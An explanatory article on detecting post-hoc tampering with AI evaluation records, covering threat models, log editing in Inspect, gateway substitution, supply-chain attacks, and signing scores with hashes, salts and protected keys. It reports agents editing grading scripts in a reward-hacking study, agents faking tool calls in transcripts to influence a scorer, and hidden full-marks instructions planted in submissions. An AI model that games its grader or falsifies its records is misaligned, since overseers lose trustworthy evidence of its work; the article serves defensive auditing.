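# Tampering with AI evaluation results after they are produced, and how signed records expose it

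## What an evaluation record contains and what it means to tamper with it

In an AI evaluation, either an AI system scores people's work, such as a grant proposal or an exam answer, or people test an AI system, usually by grading its answers to a fixed set of questions or prompts. Each evaluation produces an evaluation record, which stores the input, the output, the score, the written reasons for the score (the justification) and the settings used. Funders, regulators and customers rarely watch an evaluation run, so they base their decisions on the record or on a figure computed from many records. Anyone who can secretly change a record can therefore change those decisions.

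### An AI that judges people's work

Research funders have begun to sort applications with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The La Caixa Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, used one to screen out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, Science|Business reported. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) describes the procedure. The model scores the proposals, and two human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects a proposal without a full review if the model and both experts judge it weak. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, limits the models to organising and summarising submissions and leaves every decision to people, according to its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*.

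The input changes form before it reaches the model. Sandström and Thelwall tested several models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. They scanned the paper forms, converted the scans to text, corrected the errors by hand, translated the applications written in Swedish, and left out figures and personal details. They combined each text with a prompt that asked for a report ending in scores from 0 to 4 for research question, methodology and applicant competence. The numbers at the end of the report are the score, and the text above them is the justification.

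*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) assumes a fuller output: scores on each dimension of a scoring rubric, justifications, flags where the model is uncertain, and cues for where human reviewers should look. A human panel reads all of it and makes the funding decision.

For example, an agency uses a model to score 1,000 grant proposals from 0 to 10. A proposal needs at least 7.0 to go forward, and one gets 6.4.

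### An AI under test

When the AI itself is being tested, the path has an extra step because something else has to grade its answers. For example, in Inspect, the open-source testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each test item has an input and a target, which is either the expected answer or a criterion for judging an answer. The tested model produces an output, and a grader compares the output with the target.

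The grader can be a few lines of code. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* has one that takes the last number in the answer to "What is 18 * 7?" and marks the item correct if that number is within 1% of 126. For open-ended answers, the grader is usually a second AI model. It reads the question, the answer and the criterion, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a line giving the grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. A program searches the text for that line and copies the letter into the score. The grader's full text is saved as the justification in a field called "explanation". Inspect then counts each C as 1 and each I as 0 and averages them.

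UK AISI's *Log Files* lists what Inspect saves in a log file: the task, the model, the time, the generation settings, the aggregate results, and every item's input, output, target and score. By default, Inspect writes the file to an ordinary folder on the machine that ran the test. Somebody later copies the aggregate figure into a report or onto a web page.

In the safety-test example, a developer gives a model 500 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model may fail at most 2.0% of them, or ten prompts, but it fails 12, or 2.4%. These numbers are realistic. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran 500 prompts per benchmark against a small Llama model and found toxic output in 2.4% of cases in one set-up.

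| Part of the record | Grant example | Safety-test example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text of one proposal | One prompt |
| Output | The model's report on the proposal | The tested model's answer |
| Score | 6.4 out of 10 | Pass or fail |
| Justification | The reasons in the report | The grader's written reasons |
| Settings | Model version, rubric, prompt | Tested model, grader, generation settings |
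| Published figure | The list of proposals at 7.0 or above | 12 of 500 failed (2.4%) |

### Changing the result after the model has produced it

Bicakci uses the term "post-hoc output tampering" for cases where an internal actor, either a malicious operator or a compromised layer of software, alters scores or justifications after the model has generated them but before the system records them. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the machines. Here the term also covers changes made after recording, because an insider who edits the stored file gets the same result as one who intercepts the score before it is recorded.

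In the grant example, an insider changes the 6.4 to 7.1 and the proposal goes forward. The average of the 1,000 scores moves by only 0.0007, so no summary statistic will reveal the change. The justification might, because a panel member who reads lukewarm reasons next to a 7.1 could question the score. A careful insider would therefore rewrite the reasons too. In the safety test, the insider changes three failures to passes, which leaves nine failures in 500, or 1.8%, and puts the model under the limit.

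Human review is more likely to catch a lowered score than a raised one. Under La Caixa's procedure, an insider who lowers a proposal's score makes it more likely that two experts will look at the proposal again. Raising a weak proposal's score lets it skip that check. It still has to pass a full review, but nobody checks whether the model actually produced that score.

Rerunning an evaluation is limited as a test for tampering because results can vary even when nobody has altered them. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model in three set-ups and got toxicity rates of 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%. They attributed the differences to the randomness with which a model picks its words. A limit of 2.0% falls within that range, so a reported 1.8% looks ordinary whether or not someone doctored it. AI graders vary as well, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* warns that grades for borderline answers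 can change from run to run. Having another model score a grant proposal provides even weaker evidence. In Sandström and Thelwall's data, the average rank correlation was 0.34 between two models' scores and 0.22 between a model's scores and the experts' average, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If another model gives the doctored proposal a 6.4, that proves very little. An auditor needs some trace of the original output, made before the insider could access it.

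Evaluation software often leaves no such trace. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its current release produces unsigned result files that any party in the chain could edit. It lists signing as planned work.

### Five other ways to get a wrong score

Post-hoc tampering makes the record differ from what the grader produced. Four other problems corrupt the score earlier, so the record is misleading even though it matches the grader's output. A fifth problem, honest error, can occur before or after grading.

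Someone can manipulate the input. In Bicakci's "input silencing", the model receives the submission without the passages that would have lowered its score, and faithfully grades what it was given. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the text the model read with the file the applicant sent.

Applicants can attack an AI grader without inside access by hiding an instruction to award full marks in the document, for example in white text on a white page, PDF metadata or hidden comments. An AI under test can try something similar by imitating the grader's formatting in its answer. Inspect's default grading prompt therefore includes a random code in the markers around each field. The code is generated only after the answer exists, so the answer cannot contain it.

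A swapped model or rubric is harder to spot from the results. The swap may be deliberate, or someone may have loaded last year's rubric by mistake. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) measured how often evaluators accept AI systems that someone has altered in this way. A rule-based evaluator accepted 88.6% on average, and a stronger one built on the model GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Some swaps leave every output on the test unchanged, for instance because they act only when a trigger appears, so testing outputs alone can't find them. Comparing fingerprints of the components finds them without running any prompts.

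If test questions leak and developers train a model on them, the model can earn a high score, and the record of that score will still be accurate. Schnabl and colleagues keep the test data confidential for this reason, and *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* plans a sealed mode in which developers cannot read the expected answers. Similarly, a grant applicant who knows the rubric well enough can write for it.

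Honest errors are hard to separate from tampering because correcting them also means changing a score after the fact. The example edit in UK AISI's Inspect documentation replaces a score because of "a bug in the model grader". Inspect keeps the old value and attaches an author and a reason to the new one. This is good bookkeeping, but whoever makes the edit types in the author and the reason, and the same documentation explains how to load a log, change it and write it back.

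A tamperer can also misuse an excuse of this sort. Inspect distinguishes bad answers from grader failures. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, if the program cannot find a verdict in the grader's text, the item counts as unscored and is left out of the average. An insider in the safety test could relabel three of the 12 failures as grader faults. That would leave nine failures in 497 scored prompts, or 1.8%, without marking any failure as a pass. The count of unscored items would visibly rise by three.

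### Hashes

The fingerprints mentioned above are hashes. A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short, fixed-length value called a hash or digest. The same data always gives the same hash. According to the definition used by NIST, the US standards agency, changing a single bit of the data yields a completely different hash. In an example from Computer Science Wiki, the SHA-224 hash of a sentence about a quick brown fox begins 730e109b without a full stop. Adding the full stop changes 111 of the hash's 224 bits, and the new hash begins 619cba8e.

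Suppose the agency hashes the record of the proposal that scored 6.4 on the day of the evaluation and gives the hash to the applicant. A year later, an auditor hashes the stored record again. If the record now contains 7.1, the two hashes will not match, so the auditor learns that something changed, though not what. If the agency had instead kept the first hash in the same folder as the record, the insider could have changed the score, computed a new hash and replaced the old one.

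### Signatures and keys

A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a secret key. The signer has two matching numbers, a secret key (often called a private key) and a public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes how the signer uses the secret key to make a signature, normally from the hash of the data, and how anyone can check it with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified it since.

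A toy version of RSA, one of the methods in the standard, shows how this works. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. Say the record with the score of 6.4 has the hash 6. (Real hashes are enormously larger.)

1. The signer raises 6 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 30. That is the signature.
2. A checker raises 30 to the power 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 6. It matches the record's hash, so the signature is good.
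3. An insider changes the score to 7.1, and the altered record has a different hash, say 17. The old signature still gives 6, so the check fails.

The insider needs the secret key to make a signature that fits 17. In the toy version, anyone could work out the key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor today. Large quantum computers could change that, and in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards designed to resist them.

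*MemStrata* (2026), a paper on a memory system for language models, says the signatures on its own release reveal changes made after signing but cannot stop a malicious reporter from inventing a run or picking the favourable results.

### Preventing and detecting

Hashes and signatures expose changes to a record but don't prevent them. They work like a paper seal across a filing cabinet drawer. Anyone can tear the seal, but the tear will show. A record protected this way is usually called tamper-evident.

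The agency in the grant example could also make its score file read-only. That would stop a clerk from changing the 6.4, but not the system administrator, who can lift the restriction, change the score to 7.1 and put the restriction back. A signature will not stop the administrator either, but the altered record will fail verification the next time someone checks the signature.

Someone has to check the signature using a public key that did not come from the administrator. Otherwise, the administrator could sign the altered record with a new key and supply the matching public key. The administrator must also be unable to use the real secret key. Under NIST's standard, the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret, which is difficult when the person suspected of tampering runs the computer that stores it. In Bicakci's design, protected hardware generates the key and keeps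 it out of the operator's reach.

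## Finding the points where a score can be changed

A threat model lists who could attack a system, what each attacker can reach and what each would gain. For an evaluation system, it should also include the trace each change would leave, since the record is supposed to expose changes. Without such a list, designers can easily put a signature in the wrong place and sign a score that someone has already altered.

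### Drawing up a threat model

Bicakci identifies four parties to a grant evaluation. The applicant wants a high score. The agency runs the process and wants results it can defend. The model provider supplies the model, and an auditor checks individual evaluations, for example when an applicant appeals. If the agency runs its own model, the system is simpler, but no outside company holds its own copy of the model's output.

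Bicakci also considers the hosting company, whose staff control the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer. Bicakci worries that these staff could read the model and the rubric, but on ordinary hardware the same access also lets them change data in memory.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secretly modified AI models, names four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. Insiders and AI agents matter most for evaluation records because insiders already have access, and an AI agent under test may have it too if its working folder also holds the grading code.

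The person drawing up the threat model next follows one score from the model to the published figure. At each place where a program stores the score or passes it on, they write down who can change it, what a change would achieve and where it would be visible. A typical system has seven such places.

| Layer | Who can write there | What a change achieves | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Engineers at the provider or agency, the hosting company | A different model answers, or the output changes before it leaves | The provider's own log, if the provider saved the output before the change |
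| Gateway or proxy | The gateway's operator, the authors of its software | An altered output, or an altered verdict from an AI grader | A mismatch with the provider's log |
| Grader and score extraction | Anyone who can edit the grading code, sometimes the tested agent | A wrong score for a genuine output | A mismatch between score and justification, or a changed hash of the code |
| Evaluation framework | Whoever installs the software, the maintainers of every library it loads | Any field, before the first save | The hashes of the installed packages |
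| Log file or database | Anyone with write permission | Any field, after the first save | An earlier copy or hash kept elsewhere |
| Aggregation script | Analysts | A wrong total from correct scores | A recalculation from the individual items |
| Report | Its authors, web editors | A wrong published figure | A comparison with the log |

The true output first exists on the model server. The score first exists as a separate value in the code that extracts it from the grader's text. Each later layer copies from the one before, so an altered value reaches the report. If someone at the gateway changes the proposal's score from 6.4 to 7.1, the extraction code reads 7.1 and the framework saves it. A hash of the saved record will still match, because the record already contained 7.1 when it was hashed.

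An auditor therefore needs a copy of the score from a layer before the one where it was changed, and the person who changed it must not control that copy. In many systems one administrator can write to the framework, the log and the aggregation script, so comparing the three proves little.

### The gateway

Many programs reach a model through a gateway (also called a router, relay or proxy), which offers several companies' models through a single address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a separate connection to the provider. The gateway therefore handles the text unencrypted, and the client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the model and the client that would let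 the client detect a substitution.

When an AI model does the grading, the tested model's answer can pass through the gateway first, followed by the grader's verdict. In Inspect, UK AISI's testing tool, that verdict is a single letter.

Some gateway operators abuse their position. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones, and found that one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two routers did so only under certain conditions, so a tester who sent only a few requests could easily miss it.

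In a later test of better-known services, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), researchers screened 3,332 responses from 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no insertions. They also put knowledge questions to the relays and to the official services. Nine of the 20 relays gave answers that differed enough from the official ones to be flagged for at least one model. The cause could be a cheaper model, changed instructions or stored answers, and the method cannot distinguish between them. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a flag.

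Differences of this kind have probably reached published research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that 187 academic papers had used. Its closer audit of three services found signs that some of their endpoints ran a different model from the one advertised. None of these studies looked for altered evaluation scores.

The provider's log is the best evidence of a change at the gateway. Except in batch mode, Inspect saves the identifiers that OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers attach to each request and response. UK AISI says this lets users point a provider to a specific request. An auditor could compare the answer in the evaluation record with the provider's copy, if the provider kept one and is willing to share it. A router makes this harder because it usually sends requests from its own account with the provider, so the auditor may need the router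 operator's help to investigate the router.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. It can be set to keep them for every call, which takes more storage but gives the auditor more to compare.

### When the tested agent can edit the grader

AI agents that write software often work in a folder of files, and in some tests that folder also contains the grading program. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied this setup in *RewardHackingAgents*, using three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging whether film reviews were positive. Each run started with a fresh folder containing a training script, an evaluation script and a reference script for calculating the true score. The agent proposed edits, a separate program applied them, and then training and evaluation ran. The researchers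 logged which files the run opened and checked whether the evaluation script's hash had changed.

The experiment compared four set-ups. The first had no protection. The second took the score from a clean copy of the grading code outside the agent's folder. The third blocked access to the test data during training but left the grading code editable. The fourth combined both protections. Scripted attacks, which deliberately tried everything, ran 120 times per set-up with each of two language models. Ordinary agents, which were told to improve the score but not told to cheat, ran 240 times per set-up with each model. The results were the same for both models.

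| Set-up | Scripted attack changed the score | Scripted attack read the test data | Ordinary agent compromised the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean grading code outside the folder | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, but in half the runs they tried to change the evaluation. Moving the grading code out of their reach stopped those attempts from working, but increased the median run time by about 25% to 31%. Full protection added only about 2% to the run time of a control agent that edited nothing.

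The 50% figure counts any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. The ordinary runs were split evenly between two kinds of agent, so an exact half could mean that one kind always edited the script and the other never did. Both language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, are small and old. The experiment gives strong evidence that this layer is exposed, but much weaker evidence about how a current model would behave.

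With the control agent, the reported score and the reference score still disagreed in seven of 120 unprotected runs with TinyLlama and four of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen classed these runs as inconclusive because neither the hash nor the file log showed signs of interference. A mismatch therefore gives auditors a reason to investigate, but they need a second piece of evidence to call it tampering.

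Real tests have the same weakness. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audited tests for AI agents, including FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark. FrontierSWE's verifier runs after the agent in the same isolated environment and saves the score to a file there. The program that collects the results reads that file without recalculating the score or checking a hash. The agent can write to the folder that holds the file, so the collected score may not have come from the verifier.

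### Libraries between the model and the record

An evaluation framework loads dozens of software packages that strangers maintain. Each package runs with the framework's permissions and can change a score before the framework saves it, so an attacker who controls one doesn't need a login to the agency's systems.

LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' models and can also run as a gateway, shows how such an attack could start. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public store for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers put code in the file that runs the gateway, and this code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to an outside server.

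LiteLLM did not report any altered model outputs. But the malicious code ran inside a program that carries prompts and answers, so the attackers could have altered them. The stolen keys could also allow tampering later. UK AISI's instructions for storing Inspect logs in Amazon's cloud put the address of the log folder and the keys to it in the same settings file, and anyone who stole those keys could write to the logs.

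Estimates of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, repeats a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the sources disagree mostly about how long the packages were available.

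Many users got the bad versions automatically, since PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official ready-made image was unaffected because it specifies exact versions of everything it needs. The malicious code was discovered by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug in the code started an endless chain of processes and brought down a machine. Without that bug, the code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

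An evaluation record can preserve evidence of such an incident by listing every package the framework loaded. In this incident, the version numbers alone would identify the affected runs. If someone modified a package on the agency's own machine without changing its version number, only a hash of the package would reveal the change. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists each package with its hash, and warns that the common command "pip freeze" saves only names and versions.

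The record should also include the framework's version, because ordinary bugs can make logs unreliable. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two fixes from October 2026 that affect how far to trust older Inspect logs. Before these fixes, logged inputs and outputs could change when an agent later edited a message, and an agent's commands could bypass the recording of the transcript. That month UK AISI also added a filter that can transform a model's responses on their way to certain outside agents. The filter has legitimate uses, but a threat model should list who can set it.

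### The saved log

Once the framework has saved a log, changing it takes no special skill. Inspect has several functions for editing logs, and evaluators need them because graders have bugs, human reviewers overrule graders, and some test items turn out to be broken.

The basic function, edit_score, changes one item's score and keeps the old value in a history. It also records the time, adds an entry to the item's list of events and recalculates the averages. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two similar commands for finished logs. The "exclude" command takes an item out of the averages. The "zero" command gives the item the score that an empty attempt would have received, which the user gets by first rerunning the item with a program that does nothing. Both commands recalculate the results, rewrite the log file in place and keep the earlier score in the history with an author and a reason.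 If the user gives no author, Inspect uses the name set in git, a program that tracks changes to code, or the computer's user name if git has no name set. Users choose their own git name, so the author field doesn't prove who made the change.

In the safety-test example, excluding three of the 12 failures or relabelling them as grader faults would lower the rate to 1.8%. Zeroing them would probably do the same, because an empty answer to a prompt about weapons contains nothing harmful and would normally pass, whereas an empty attempt at a maths problem fails. In each case the history would list three changes, but a reader who looked only at the percentage would miss them.

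Inspect can also rescore an old log without running the tested model again, which saves money. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* says that, by default, the new scores are added next to the old ones in a new file with "-scored" in its name. Users can instead choose to replace the old scores and to overwrite the original file. Doing both leaves no copy of the original scores unless one exists elsewhere.

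Nothing in the file stops anyone from editing the history itself, because the history, the events and the author's name are ordinary fields in the same log as the score. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a function that accepts a complete log from the user and saves it. One of the two file formats is plain text, which can be edited directly. UK AISI warns about logs from other people: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." Its documentation describes the edit history as a complete audit trail, which is true as long as everyone makes changes with the functions provided.

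For logs in Amazon's cloud storage, Inspect can block a save if someone else has changed the file since the user opened it. This safeguard prevents colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but it does not stop someone from opening the latest version and deliberately changing it.

Removing the editing functions wouldn't make the logs safer, because people would edit the files directly and leave no history. Protection has to come from outside the file, either from storage that prevents overwriting or from a hash stored where the editor can't change it. A PyPI add-on, *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, takes the second approach. It compares a log's hash with an earlier one and reports tampering if they differ. An honest correction would also change the hash, so it needs to be recorded separately.

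Other products record even less about a change. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a gateway that logs the requests passing through it. Its *Patch Gateway Log* documents a call that changes the score, feedback and metadata of an existing log entry. The caller supplies the entry's identifier and the new values, but there is no parameter for an author, a reason or the previous score. The example response reports only that the call succeeded.

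The call is a reasonable way to attach a rating to an answer after a review. It has no parameter for changing the logged prompt or answer, so an auditor could grade the answer again. But if the grant agency used this field as its official score, a person with the right key could replace 6.4 with 7.1, and the entry might show no trace of the original score. The agency would have to ask Cloudflare whether it keeps a separate record of such calls.

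Some services offer no function for editing logged events. LatticeFlow AI's *Audit Log Integrity*, which assessed a hosted platform for Claude agents, found no API call for changing or deleting an individual event. This restricts the platform's customers but not necessarily the company that runs the servers, so the threat model lists that company separately.

### The total and the report

Changes in the last two layers are the easiest to find. Inspect stores the aggregate results in a header, separately from the individual items, and has an option to write a new header without changing the items. A log could therefore show a failure rate of 1.8% when 12 of its 500 items (2.4%) were failures, and anyone with the full log can find the mismatch by counting them.

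People often skip that check because full logs can be several gigabytes. UK AISI suggests reading only the header when a user just needs the aggregate scores, which is sensible for everyday work but not for an audit.

A reader of the published report can do the same count only if the evaluator releases the items. *MemStrata*, a paper on a memory system for language models, recommends that third-party reports include the complete requests and responses, the grader's settings and every failure. A grant agency can't publish its applicants' proposals, but it can give an auditor all 1,000 scores. The auditor can then check that every proposal listed as going forward has a score of at least 7.0 in the log.

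### How often it happens

There are few public cases of this exact threat. None of the incidents and measurements above involves an insider or a compromised program changing an AI evaluation's score after the grader produced it.

In the nearest public case, the AI agents under test tampered with the record of their evaluation during the run rather than afterward. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents from an incident in July 2026. It found faked tool calls in more than 7% of them, so those transcripts did not show what the agents had done. Many of the agents had wanted to alter their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them.

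The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that tampering is rare, because few evaluation records contain anything that would reveal it and a changed result can look like normal variation between runs. Atinafu and Cohen could detect tampering because they checked the hash of the evaluation script and compared the reported score with a reference score. Wu and colleagues could detect odd answers because they had official answers to compare them with. Most evaluators have no reference score or official answers to check against.

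To assess its own risk, an agency can count the accounts, keys and programs that can write to each layer, then work out how many of them could raise a score from 6.4 to 7.1 without leaving a trace outside their own control. It cannot estimate this risk by counting incidents elsewhere.

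## Signing a score where it is produced

Because a signature only exposes later changes, a program should sign each score as soon as the score exists, before the evaluation framework, the log file and the aggregation script handle it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect everything the signature should cover, such as the proposal's identifier, the score and the justification.
2. Write those fields in canonical form, which is one agreed way of turning a record into bytes.
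3. Hash the bytes.
4. Sign the hash with the secret key.
5. Hand the record and its signature to someone the operator doesn't control, such as an auditor. If the record is confidential, hand over only the hash and the signature.

Without the last step, an insider who can obtain new signatures could replace both the record and its signature.

### The fields that one signature must cover

Suppose the agency signs only the score. Proposal P-212 earned a 7.8, and proposal P-417 earned a 6.4. An insider copies the 7.8 and its signature into P-417's record. The signature still passes verification because the signed data doesn't identify the proposal. Reusing genuine signed data where it doesn't belong is called a replay. Signing each field in the record blocks some kind of replay or substitution.

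| Field | What an insider could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Present a score from a trial run as the official one |
| Item identifier | File another proposal's 7.8 under this proposal |
| Input hash | Have the model grade an improved text and file the score under the original |
| Model and grader versions | Use a more lenient model or an old copy of the grading code |
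| Prompt and rubric hashes | Grade with softer instructions or last year's rubric |
| Raw output | Copy the wrong number from the model's report and replace the report |
| Score | Change 6.4 to 7.1 |
| Justification | Rewrite the reasons to suit a new score |
| Time | Pass off an old evaluation as a recent one |
| Sequence number | Remove or insert a record without leaving a gap or a duplicate |

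A single signature has to cover all of these fields. If the agency signed each field separately, an insider could put P-212's signed score next to P-417's signed identifier, and every signature would still verify.

Some of the fields are less reliable than they look. A version name identifies a model only if the provider never changes what runs under that name. An agency that runs its own model can record the hash of the model's files instead. The time usually comes from a clock that the operator can set.

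Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list further details worth recording about a training run, including the random seeds and a checksum of the logs. Most of these would also be useful in an evaluation record, because an auditor needs the original seeds to rerun an evaluation.

### Canonical form

Most evaluation software stores records as JSON, a text format made of names and values. The same JSON record can take many forms. One program might save the grant record like this, with most of the fields left out here for space:

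```
{
  "run": "2026-A",
  "item": "P-417",
  "seq": 418,
  "score": 6.40,
  "justification": "Clear aims, thin methods."
}
```

Another program might write 6.4 instead of 6.40. The score is the same, but the bytes differ, so the hash differs and the signature check fails. Databases and spreadsheets often reformat numbers. If harmless reformatting keeps causing failed checks, auditors will start to ignore them.

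Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, describe a widely available solution called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. It removes the spaces and line breaks between elements, sorts the names alphabetically and writes each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. Lists keep their order. The grant record then has only one possible form:

```
{"item":"P-417","justification":"Clear aims, thin methods.","run":"2026-A","score":6.4,"seq":418}
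```

The signing program hashes this line, and a checker rebuilds the same line from whatever version of the record it receives.

| Change to the saved record | Signature over the saved bytes | Signature over the canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 becomes 7.1 | Fails | Fails |
| 6.4 becomes 6.40 | Fails | Passes |
| Fields appear in another order | Fails | Passes |
| Score stored as text, "6.4" becomes "6.40" | Fails | Fails |
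| An "é" becomes an "e" plus a separate accent | Fails | Fails |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong because the scheme leaves text unchanged. Scores should therefore be stored as numbers. A program that changes how accented letters are encoded will break the signature on a justification, even though the text looks the same.

An insider could exploit a record with two fields named "score", one containing 6.4 and the other 7.1, because JSON programs differ in which one they use. The checker might read 6.4 and accept the signature while the panel's screen shows 7.1. Rundgren and colleagues forbid duplicate names, but this only helps if the checker rejects them.

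The scheme also keeps only about 16 digits of a number, so 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 come out identical. Run numbers and random seeds this long should be stored as text.

The agency could also avoid canonical forms by saving the exact bytes it signed. JSON Web Signature, a common format for signed data, does this by encoding the record as a string of letters and digits. People can't easily read that string, so they tend to keep a readable copy next to it, and the signature doesn't protect the copy.

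### Hiding a score inside a hash

The agency may want to publish its hashes on the day of the evaluation, weeks before it announces any results. This would commit it to the scores without revealing them.

However, hashing a bare score does not hide it. A scale from 0 to 10 with one decimal place has only 101 possible scores, so anyone can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. In the safety test, each item is a pass or a fail, so there are only two results to try. Publishing a signature instead doesn't help, because anyone with the public key can test it against each possible score.

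Hashing the whole record makes the score harder to guess because the record includes a long justification. But an applicant who has the justification and knows the other fields could still find the score by trying all 101 possible values.

The usual fix is a salt, a random value that the agency hashes together with the score. A snooper who doesn't know the salt would have to test the guess "6.4" with every possible salt, and a 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. To reveal the score later, the agency gives the applicant both the 6.4 and the salt. The applicant hashes them together and compares the result with the published hash. To claim that the score was 7.1, the agency would have to find a salt that produces the same hash with 7.1, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function.

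Each record needs its own salt. If the agency used the same one for all 1,000 proposals, the first applicant to receive it could work out everybody else's score. The agency also has to keep the salts safe, since without them it can't prove what a hash was computed from. If the score and the justification have separate salts, the agency can reveal one and keep the other confidential.

### Who holds the key

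Signing a score doesn't expose tampering by an insider who can use the secret key, so who holds the key matters more than the signature method.

| Key holder | What a valid signature shows | What an insider at the agency can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Someone with access to the key approved the record | Sign a changed score, given that access |
| The model provider | The provider's system returned this text | Send a doctored prompt, or copy the wrong score from the text |
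| A separate signing service | The service received this record | Change the score before sending it |
| A hardware security module | Someone with access to the module asked for the signature | Ask the module to sign a changed score |
| Two parties jointly | Both parties approved the record | Mislead a second signer who doesn't check |

A key held by the operator still stops outsiders and any staff who can edit the database but can't use the key. It also creates evidence against the operator. If an applicant holds a signed 6.4 and the agency later produces a signed 7.1 for the same run and proposal, the two records prove that the agency's key signed contradictory results. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats all signed claims about AI models this way. Readers decide whether to trust the signer, and trust the signer less if a claim turns out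 to be false.

The model provider is a better signer when the agency is the suspect. In a March 2026 draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Sharif proposes that providers sign every output with a key tied to a specific copy of the model. Such a signature would also expose changes made at a gateway. It has to cover the prompt as well as the output, because otherwise an insider could ask the model to repeat a report that ends in 7.1 and get a valid signature on it. The provider signs only the text, so an auditor has to extract the score from it again. This option fails in the safety test, because the developer who wants the good result is also the model's provider.

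A separate signing service can sign finished records that the agency sends, but it then cannot verify that the scores are real. The service can instead send the proposal to the model and sign the reply, so that the agency never handles an unsigned score. This gives the service access to confidential proposals, and its own staff could tamper with the scores.

Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, usually leaves no permanent key to steal. The signer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that expires quickly. Sigstore also records every signing in a public log, and Google recommends it as the default for signing AI models. But the login then needs protection instead of the key. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

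A hardware security module is a device that stores a key and signs on request without ever releasing the key. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for signing the requests that language models send to outside tools. Its security analysis assumes that an attacker can't extract the key from such a module. That assumption is reasonable, but our insider can get an altered record signed without extracting the key, by sending the module the record's hash. The module normally receives only a hash, so it can't distinguish a record with a score of 7.1 from one with a score of 6.4.

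Jamshidi and colleagues add a check before signing that tests whether the fields are valid, the structure is right and the sender has permission. An altered score of 7.1 would pass because it is a valid score. To catch the change, the signer needs its own copy of the model's output and must extract the score from it. Having the module count its signatures can help a little, if the insider can't reset the count. For example, 1,001 signatures for 1,000 proposals would be a discrepancy to investigate.

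Two parties can share the signing, either by each adding a signature or by splitting one key mathematically so that neither can sign alone. An insider then has to corrupt or deceive both. This only works if the second party checks the score against an independent source, such as the provider's own log. A second party that signs whatever the agency sends is no better than the hardware module. Joint signing also stops the evaluation whenever either signer is offline.

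### The gap between the output and the signature

Even if nobody at the agency can misuse the key, an insider or a compromised software library can still change the score before it reaches the signer.

Operating systems have a similar problem with their logs. To save time, a computer often collects new log entries in memory and protects them in batches. An attacker who takes over the machine can alter or delete the entries that are still waiting, including those that recorded the break-in. The system can prevent this by protecting each new entry before it does anything else, though it then runs somewhat slower.

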